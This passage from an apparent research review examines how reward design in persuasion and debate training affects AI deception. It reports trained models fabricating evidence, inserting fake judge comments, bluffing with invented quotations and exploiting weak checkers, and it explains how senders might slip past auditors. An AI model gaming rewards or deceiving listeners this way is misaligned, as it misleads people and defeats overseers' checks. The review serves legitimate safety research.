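However, the charge is for each kind of tactic, so a sixth fabrication costs no more than the first. Take the credulous juror who triples the odds of guilt for every claim, and suppose one genuine claim has brought its belief to 0.25:

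| Invented claims | Final belief | Gain over honesty | Gain after one charge of 0.3 | Gain after 0.3 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.44 | −0.76 |

The single penalty deters the AI from fabricating one claim but not from fabricating two. Penalising each fabricated claim would deter all the fabrications in this case, and the auditor already lists them separately. However, the auditor would have more chances to raise a false alarm on long honest arguments.

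*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a related weakness in training models to give medical advice. A judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum. A model that misses an emergency can make up the lost points by meeting easy criteria, such as including a reminder to stay hydrated. Under this reward, a small model's score on such lists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The proposed fix groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the two scores were 35.0 and 36.8, so the fix recovered only part of the loss on the doctors' criteria.

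The equivalent in persuasion would be to give no reward for any conversation where the auditor finds a misaligned tactic. Suppose honest argument shifts the juror by 0.4, fabrication shifts the juror by 0.8, and the auditor catches 60% of fabrications. If the reward equals the shift and detection subtracts a penalty of 0.3, fabrication gets an average reward of 0.62, more than the 0.4 for honest argument. If detection cancels the whole reward, fabrication averages only 0.32. But if honest argument would shift the juror by only 0.1, fabrication still gets the higher average reward, so this rule is weakest when the sender has little real evidence.

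*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes a way to test a reward without first training a model on it. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under the new reward. A developer could similarly insert an invented witness into honest prosecution speeches and see whether the juror's belief rises by more than the penalty.

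### What worked in the Old Bailey trials

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent misaligned tactics without changing the reward. They gave the sender definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. For some senders they added clean demonstrations, which were 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no misaligned tactics. The sender learned to imitate these before reinforcement learning began. The table shows the change in misaligned tactics per trial at that point:

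| Preparation | 4B sender | 8B sender |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and its own clean conversations | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean conversations | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Most of this wore off once the senders trained on belief shift alone, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. This is roughly what one would expect, because instructions and examples make the sender try fewer inventions but don't reduce the reward for any it does try.

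One sender had the full list of forbidden tactics in its instructions. It promised "No false claims or misrepresentation" and then produced a letter dated 1 November 1849. It described that date as a week before an assault, but the assault took place two days later, on 3 November.

Charging for tactics had a larger and more lasting effect. These are the results after 200 training steps with the charge:

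| Sender and preparation | Change in misaligned tactics | Increase in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, instructions | −56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8B, instructions | −55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4B, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8B, instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −60.5% | 48.5% |

Without the penalty, and with the standard instructions, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for the 4B sender and 132% for the 8B sender. Wei and colleagues take the smaller gains with the penalty as a sign that the senders did not explore enough effective honest tactics. That may be part of the reason, but some of the lost persuasion had presumably come from invented evidence, since a prosecutor with little real evidence shouldn't be raising a sceptical juror's belief to 0.96.

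The best senders' balance between persuasion and misaligned tactics was similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar with a 14B sender and with a different juror model.

The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones. Telling the juror what probability to reach is probably easy to give up, whereas invented evidence supplies what the juror has asked for. The training algorithm may also contribute to the difference. If every attempt at a trial contains a fabrication, they all lose the same 0.3, so the penalty doesn't change their advantages under GRPO. The sender can learn to avoid fabrication only once some attempts contain none. This might explain why clean examples helped more when Wei and colleagues combined them with the penalty.

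They also tried teaching the senders to recognise fabrications. During training, the senders had to classify four kinds of statement as true or false: real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed, and fabrications from earlier conversations. The paraphrases and altered details were meant to stop the senders from relying on length or style. The senders became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but used about as many misaligned tactics as senders trained on belief shift alone. The penalty reduced misaligned tactics without making senders much better at spotting fabrications. Teaching senders to recognise fabrications seems to help little if they are still rewarded for using them.

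### Charging for false beliefs instead of tactics

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. They take a set of facts, such as five features of a house, and add up the errors in the listener's beliefs about them. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(total error after − total error before) / number of messages from the sender

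Suppose a buyer starts by giving a 0.5 probability each to a house having a garage and being quiet, when neither is true. The seller raises these to 0.9 and 0.7 in two messages. The total error rises from 1.0 to 1.6, so belief misalignment is 0.3.

Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.67 with the share of messages that a model judged deceptive, and 0.61 with the share containing false information. They also correlated at 0.74 with how much the listener's beliefs changed, regardless of whether the beliefs became more accurate. With 60 conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

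Unlike a list of tactics, belief misalignment can catch a seller who misleads with true statements, for instance by talking about all the space for a car when the house has no garage. But it has several gaps that follow from the formula:

- Honesty about minor features can make up for a lie about an important one. Correcting four beliefs by 0.4 each reduces the error by 1.6, which outweighs a 0.4 increase from a lie about noise, even if noise is all the buyer cares about.
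- A lie that the buyer doesn't believe costs nothing, and neither does pressure that leaves the buyer's beliefs about the house unchanged.
- Because the formula divides by the number of messages, a seller can dilute the same deception by talking for longer.

The penalty on tactics avoids these gaps because it applies whether or not the tactic works and also covers pressure, but it covers only the tactics on the list. Measuring belief misalignment also requires knowing the relevant facts, which is easy for five features of a house and much harder for a political argument.

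Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a Llama model with about eight billion parameters to sell house viewings. These are some of their results:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment (scaled 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained on task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained on both goals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
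| Trained to minimise deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The headline result, a 77.6% reduction in deception, comes from comparing the last model with the first. Judging by its label, the last model's reward covered only deception, so the result doesn't show that a seller would stay this honest if it were also rewarded for persuasion. The model trained on both goals is a better test of that, and its belief misalignment was about 41% lower than the standard model's.

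The researchers say that task performance did not suffer significantly, although the task reward fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Training for honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained only on the task reward also ended at 0.40. Simply telling models to be truthful gave mixed results. Belief misalignment fell from 0.48 to 0.33 for one Gemma model but rose from 0.67 to 0.75 for a large Llama model.

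### Training a sender to get past the auditor

The main objection to penalties is that they favour any manipulation the auditor misses. Suppose two kinds of invention each add 0.25 to the juror's belief. The auditor catches an invented document 90% of the time, but catches a vague claim that the neighbours had their suspicions only 20% of the time. After subtracting the penalty, the average reward is -0.02 for the document and 0.19 for the vague claim. Training would therefore replace invented documents with vague claims. Detected fabrication would fall by 78%, even though every trial still contained an invention.

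Wei and colleagues' auditor makes this possible because it counts only fabricated claims that are specific and checkable, and it is instructed to put doubtful cases in a category that carries no penalty. The same auditor that set the penalties also measured the reductions of 55% to 72%. The doctoral students who checked its verdicts reviewed some conversations from penalised senders and mostly agreed with it, which is somewhat reassuring.

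The list of 11 misaligned tactics doesn't include leaving out evidence, which the penalised sender does in the Gutteridge case. The sender's first two messages draw on real evidence but never mention Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. Her testimony makes it less clear that the defendants hid the bag.

The closest evidence from persuasive chatbots comes from the booking model that Williams and colleagues trained. It stopped lying about bookings when another model filtered its training data, but it began talking users out of booking. There is more evidence from rubric-based training, the method used in the medical example.

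#### Stronger auditors

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck its answers. They looked at criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and recorded how often all three stronger models rejected that credit:

| Checker used in training | Medicine | Science |
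|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger checker made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Both checkers accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for things the answer never said, or accepted answers that only matched the general topic. These checkers gave too much credit, while a strategy auditor may penalise manipulation too little, but in both cases the model in training gains by exploiting the mistakes.

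A stronger auditor doesn't help with tactics that nobody put on the list. In the medical experiment with the stronger checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same three models, without the criteria, preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the lists of criteria was for including particular content. A list of forbidden tactics would need to cover every way an answer can mislead, and Mahmoud and colleagues point out that such a list is much harder to write than a list of what an answer should contain.

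#### Held-out audits

A developer can also keep a second auditor out of training and use it only to check progress. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this check every 20 steps with a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. In one medical experiment, the held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A developer watching only the training judge would have had no reason to stop. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the held-out auditor approves, the sender may adapt to that auditor too.

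Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single shortcut would always raise the reward. This helped only partly. In their largest science experiment, the held-out score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they ignored half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they ignored none. A developer who ignored a random half of a list of tactics at each step would halve the expected penalty for a detected tactic to 0.15, unless they also doubled the penalty.

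Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them. One could test a strategy auditor in the same way, by making it ignore invented letters and seeing how soon the sender starts inventing them.

#### Asking the listener

The listener might notice pressure that an auditor misses. Liu and colleagues proposed a question about feeling pressured. If a developer added it to the reward, the sender would lose reward whenever that feeling rose and regain it whenever it fell. A sender could therefore press hard early and reassure the listener before the end without a net loss of reward. It might also learn to say "it's entirely your choice" in every message, whether or not it eased the pressure.

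The question would probably work better for nagging than for trickery, because people who have been tricked usually don't know it. The listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, for example, were very bad at noticing inaccurate claims.

### Giving no credit for some kinds of influence

Instead of trying to catch manipulation, a developer could stop rewarding the influence that it produces. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by identifying parts of the world that an agent shouldn't use as a means to its ends, which they call delicate state. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. The agent's reward for an action is then

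the return if the agent takes the action, but the delicate state develops as it would have under a default action

They illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them, but under the new objective the person's position is delicate state, so the calculation assumes that they stay on the path even if pushed. The short way then appears to earn nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them.

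In a simulated recommendation system, the same method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Under this objective, a sender that already tends to frighten people would gain nothing from doing so, but it would have no particular reason to stop unless the tactic were penalised.

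It is not obvious how to apply this to persuasion, where the reward depends on the listener's belief. If the whole belief were off limits, nothing would be left to reward, so a developer would have to protect something narrower, such as the listener's fear or its trust in the sender. With a simulated juror, the developer could show a second copy of the juror only the real evidence that the sender cites, and reward the sender for that copy's belief shift. An invented constable or a threatening tone would then earn no reward. But the sender would still gain by leaving out inconvenient evidence, and could learn to exploit mistakes in how the evidence is extracted.

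The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened to the delicate state under the default action. A simulation can provide this, but ordinary experiments generally can't when the effects unfold over several steps, so the method is much easier to use with simulated listeners than with people.

### Written standards

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes public standards for what AI systems may say. The standards would apply to statements rather than their effects, because tracing the harm a statement causes is difficult and expensive. Abdulhai and colleagues instead judge messages by their effects, which is practical in a simulation partly because researchers can question the listener after every message.

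Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, from honesty, which means saying only what one believes. They prefer truthfulness as a standard because it doesn't require working out what a model believes. They also worry that if false statements are rewarded and honesty is the only rule, training may produce a system that sincerely believes the falsehoods, which they call "strategic delusion". Something like it may have happened to the Old Bailey senders, which accepted more fabrications as true as training went on, although there are other possible explanations. If a developer penalised senders only for inventions they recognised as false, training would reward failing to recognise them. Wei and colleagues avoid this by checking claims against the evidence, whatever the sender believes.

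Since no system can always be right, Evans and colleagues suggest banning "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as too likely to be false. The invented surveillance video would clearly qualify, because the sender had the list of evidence. The standard could become stricter as systems improve. Other bodies would certify systems and rule on disputed statements. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda.

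A ban on false statements wouldn't cover the accurate list of plane crashes or the father's guilt trip. Those would require a separate rule against manipulation, and people disagree about how to define manipulation. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publish documents describing how their models should behave, but a document affects a model's behaviour only if developers use it in prompts, training examples or rewards.

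Prompts can be effective when training doesn't reward the model for ignoring them. Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by more than half. The Old Bailey senders also had detailed written rules, but these mostly stopped working once training rewarded breaking them. For a model trained to persuade, a written standard is probably most useful for deciding what the reward should penalise.

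## Making senders compete through debate and market making

A strategy auditor catches only the tactics on its list. A rival sender that got more reward whenever the judge stopped believing the other side's case would have a reason to expose any weakness in that case, including those the auditor's list doesn't cover. In the Old Bailey trials, the rival might be a defence model that has the same evidence as the prosecutor and can tell the juror that none of it mentions a constable.

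Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of training in 2018 and called it debate. Two copies of one model defend different answers before a judge, which can be a person or a weaker model.

### Sharing a fixed reward

The judge's verdict splits a fixed reward between the two debaters. If one receives *r*, the other receives 1 − *r*, so a debater can gain only what its opponent loses, and lying raises a debater's reward only if the opponent can't expose the lie.

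Suppose a judge accepts a false answer 80% of the time when nobody finds the flaw, and 10% of the time when the opponent points it out. If the opponent finds the flaw with probability *q*, the false answer earns 0.8 − 0.7*q* on average. If a true answer earns 0.6, lying earns more only when *q* is below about 0.29. But this assumes that the opponent can't do much to discredit true answers. If invented objections cut the true answer's reward to 0.3, lying earns more until *q* reaches about 0.71.

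The premise of debate, as usually stated, is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) traces this statement to the 2018 proposal. This premise is weaker than the claim that truth has an advantage when a sender argues alone, because the truth has to win only after the other side has replied. The conspiracy-theory experiments offer some support, since the corrections more than undid the effect of the misleading conversations, although participants knew by then that the model had misled them.

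Debate might also let a judge settle questions that are too big to check directly. Suppose two models disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One model states a total for each half of the list. The other picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and they split that half the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

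### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Carro and colleagues tested a version of the premise on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, where "lying" means defending a position the model doesn't hold. They asked four models for their views on 300 questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides in front of a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

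All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people.

The judge's own opinions could explain this result more simply. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many opinions, so a debater defending its own view may often have been defending the judge's view too. It would then win more often without arguing any better. The result therefore supports the premise only weakly.

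The models could also choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge who seemed likely to disagree with them. They often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour. Letting debaters choose their answers therefore encourages honesty only if they don't expect the judge to prefer a different answer from the one they believe.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The premise also fails if a false argument is too complicated to refute. A debater might defend a false claim with a hundred steps that all look reasonable, without knowing which one is wrong. Its opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the wrong step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

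Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to reduce the problem. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is right. The estimator can doubt the claim without having to find the false part. For example, if it gives each of a hundred independent parts a 0.99 chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only 0.37.

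Their guarantee for the honest side requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The hundred-step argument isn't stable, because raising each estimate from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise the chance that the whole argument holds from 0.37 to 0.90. Few estimators could reliably tell 0.99 from 0.999.

### Early tests with judges

Much of the early work on language models compared debate with consultancy, in which one sender argues alone. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found smaller gains.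 Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see, rather than from exposing each other's mistakes.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also trained the debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy in the same way.

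Some of these comparisons put consultancy at a disadvantage, because the researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model instead writes its own solution and argues for it. In the debate version, a critic then agrees or disagrees with the solution, so neither model has to defend an answer it assesses as wrong. The judge decides whether the solution is right.

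They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The table gives gains in points on a 100-point score that averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge itself worked through the problem in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
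|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In training, each such mistake rewards a bad answer.

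With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition matters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite of an online post about the experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say instead that debate helps when the judge's capability is above some threshold. That fits the programming results, where the judge that benefited was also the best of the three at solving the problems itself. But Gemini 3 Flash benefited on the logic puzzles even though it solved only 12.5% of them, so the threshold can't be the same solving rate for both tasks.

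Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain there. But these models hadn't been trained to win, and a critic that has learned which objections move the judge may be less reliable than one simply asked for its opinion.

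### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles. The solver writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic attacks that solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is not itself trained, then judges whether the solver's final answer is right.

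The judge votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to set this reward. The judge can solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The solver starts slightly below that level and soon exceeds it.

For comparison, they also trained the solver with the same judge and no critic, and with a reward based on the correct answers:

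| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The improvement of two percentage points is modest, and the 77.3% figure comes from a single training run.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This difference matters more than the peak itself. On a task with no answer key, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had started to fall, so a method that doesn't have to be stopped at the right moment is very useful.

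The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable much longer with a critic than without one. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are no better than chance. Without a critic, the coefficient declined steadily.

The solver trained without a critic learned blatant tricks, such as using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained through debate still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same set of tricks.

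Slower training may explain part of the difference. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers, so at any given step the solver had had less chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. The lower learning rate might also explain some of the higher peak. A similarly slow run without a critic would help settle this. But matches between earlier and later versions of the model suggest that both roles had largely stopped improving after about 40% of training, so debate doesn't seem to be merely postponing the collapse.

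Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. In preliminary experiments, critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than having no critic.

#### The critic's tricks

The critic's behaviour was much less encouraging. Its standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. As in the Old Bailey trials, training overrode the instruction to be honest. This happened because the critic earns nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to the solver, but earns 0.125 for an objection that sways a single vote.

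Some of the critic's objections were good points about steps the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely saying that the solver had misread the question.

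In preliminary experiments with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players in a way like this. However, a word limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake, which can take more than 150 words.

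Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about the critic being dishonest, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, a lying critic is a problem only if it harms the solver's training.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a solver and critic on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, yet the solver became more accurate. This can happen because an algorithm such as GRPO needs only a difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a critic that attacks everything cuts these rates to 40% and 10%. The judge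 now rejects most right solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The solver would stop learning if the critic pushed both rates close to zero.

Two further experiments suggest that the effect of letting the solver reply to the critic depends on the judge. With the weakened judge, replies made the verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the standard judge, replies made no difference.

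The researchers also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it well. One rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too unpredictably for the critic to learn from. So the model could often identify wrong solutions but had trouble convincing the judge.

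#### Instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, though sometimes clumsily. In one solution it wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem correctly was the easiest way to win. Its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak, with or without a critic.

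Here the outcome-only reward selected honesty, because the judge could recognise enough correct mathematics for honesty to be rewarded. The Old Bailey juror couldn't recognise invented evidence, and training on its verdicts had the opposite effect. But this was a mild test, because a system that had learned to mislead during its own training might be much harder to correct than one following a prompt. Debate also relies on both sides trying to win, but two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

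### Selecting strategies for persuasiveness

Kenton and colleagues noticed that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. Their explanation is that the judge's exploitable mistakes may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Reedi and colleagues had found a related pattern in 2025 and drawn a more hopeful conclusion. They changed the models' prompts and left the weights alone. They started with 35 short prompts in seven families, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Models using these prompts debated questions about a story the judge couldn't see. After each of 20 generations, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the prompts that won debates, while the other paired prompts and kept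 those that helped the judge choose the right answer.

They then measured how much the judge's accuracy fell between the questions used for selection and new ones. The drop was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller for prompts selected for persuasiveness than for prompts selected for truth, and it was smaller in 83% of the comparisons. The judge was also often at least as accurate on the new questions with the prompts selected for persuasiveness.

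The experiments' design partly explains the smaller drop under selection for persuasion. Each prompt argued both sides of every question, so winning debates couldn't depend on having learned which answer was right. Selection for truth could favour prompts that happened to work on a few particular answers, and some experiments used only three questions. Persuasion's advantage was greatest with few questions, and with 100 questions the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly better under selection for truth. Accuracy on new questions is therefore more meaningful than the size of the drop. Selection for persuasion often did no worse on that measure, even without an answer key, and this is the case for using it.

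In one experiment, prompts that won more debates also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But the researchers deliberately kept one of the seven families of prompts bad, and including that family could produce a strong correlation by itself.

Dishonest prompts sometimes won. In one example run, the family of prompts based on logic and data led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family, which began with prompts such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook it in the last two. Reedi and colleagues say developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone, because doing so can encourage deception.

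### Market making

Debate splits a reward between two senders. Market making, which Hubinger (2020) proposed in *AI safety via market making*, instead sets an adversary against a forecaster. For a yes/no question, training goes like this:

1. The forecaster predicts how likely a person will think "yes" is at the end of the process.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
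3. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the prediction stops moving.
4. The person reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training scores each of the forecaster's predictions against it.

Developers then keep the forecaster to answer questions and discard the adversary.

If the prediction moves from *p* to *q*, the adversary's reward is |*q* − *p*|. This rewards belief change itself, although the belief is a forecast of what the person will think.

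Market making takes its name from prediction markets. Suppose a share costs *p* dollars and pays one dollar if the answer is yes, and a trader can act to change the true probability of yes to *q*. A dollar buys 1/*p* shares, so if *q* is higher than *p*, the expected profit per dollar is *q*/*p* − 1, or (*q* − *p*)/*p*. If *q* is lower, the trader bets on no and expects a profit of (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *p*) per dollar. Either way, the trader profits most by moving the probability as far from the price as possible. A stable price means no available action would move it. In market making the actions are arguments, so a stable forecast should be what the person would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

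#### Why the stable forecast could be honest

Suppose the question is whether the defendant stole the watch, and a person who had heard everything relevant would put the probability of guilt at 0.6. Early in training, the adversary might earn rewards like these:

| Adversary's message | Forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | 0.10 | |
| A pawnbroker testified that the defendant pawned the watch | 0.60 | 0.50 |
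| A constable saw the defendant leave by the window | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| The record mentions no constable | 0.60 | 0.30 |

At first, inventing the constable earns a reward, and so does exposing the invention. But the person ends at 0.6, and the forecaster is trained to predict that figure. It learns that a rebuttal follows the constable and stops changing its prediction when the constable appears, so inventing one no longer earns a reward. Eventually the forecaster should predict 0.6 before it reads any arguments, because it has learned what the person will believe after reading them.

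This also stops a sender from earning rewards by changing an inconsistent listener's mind back and forth, because a forecaster that knew the listener's final belief would not change its prediction.

#### Tricks that survive

All this depends on the rebuttal working. If people tend to keep believing in the constable after hearing that the record doesn't mention one, the person ends up with a belief of 0.9, and the forecaster learns to predict 0.9. No further argument moves the forecast, so it looks as settled as an honest one. The same is true of fear, flattery or a confident tone, if they change the person's final belief and nothing undoes the effect. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince people more than true ones, a problem market making shares with debate.

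His main remedy is cross-examination. Each message comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and later versions can question the copy or inspect its internal workings to look for a lie. If lies are always caught, they never affect the person's final belief and stop earning rewards. This should help with deliberate fabrication, provided the inspection tools work. It would do less about a true but misleading argument, or a made-up claim that the adversary believes.

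The adversary also has to be short-sighted, or it could earn more by releasing its evidence in tiny pieces. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano eventually rejected the idea for this reason. Hubinger thinks almost any approach needs short-sightedness, and he expects it to be easier to verify here because an overseer only has to check whether the adversary is planning beyond its next message.

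Training may not settle. The adversary gets no reward once the forecast is stable, so it gains from anything that moves the forecast again. Suppose one trick leaves the person's belief at 0.8, another leaves it at 0.2, and the process is too short to include both. If the adversary chooses between them at random, the best opening forecast is 0.5, and either trick moves it by 0.3. The forecaster can't learn to prevent this, because it can't predict which trick the adversary will choose.

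A commenter on Hubinger's post also argued that market making can answer fewer questions than debate. In a debate about the total of the list of 1,024 numbers, the judge doesn't have to check most of them, because the opponent has a reason to point out which half contains the mistake. In market making, the person has to work out the total from the arguments, which would take about a thousand additions. The adversary could shorten this by citing the forecaster's own totals for each half, but then the person would have to trust figures they can't check.

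#### Trying it with language models

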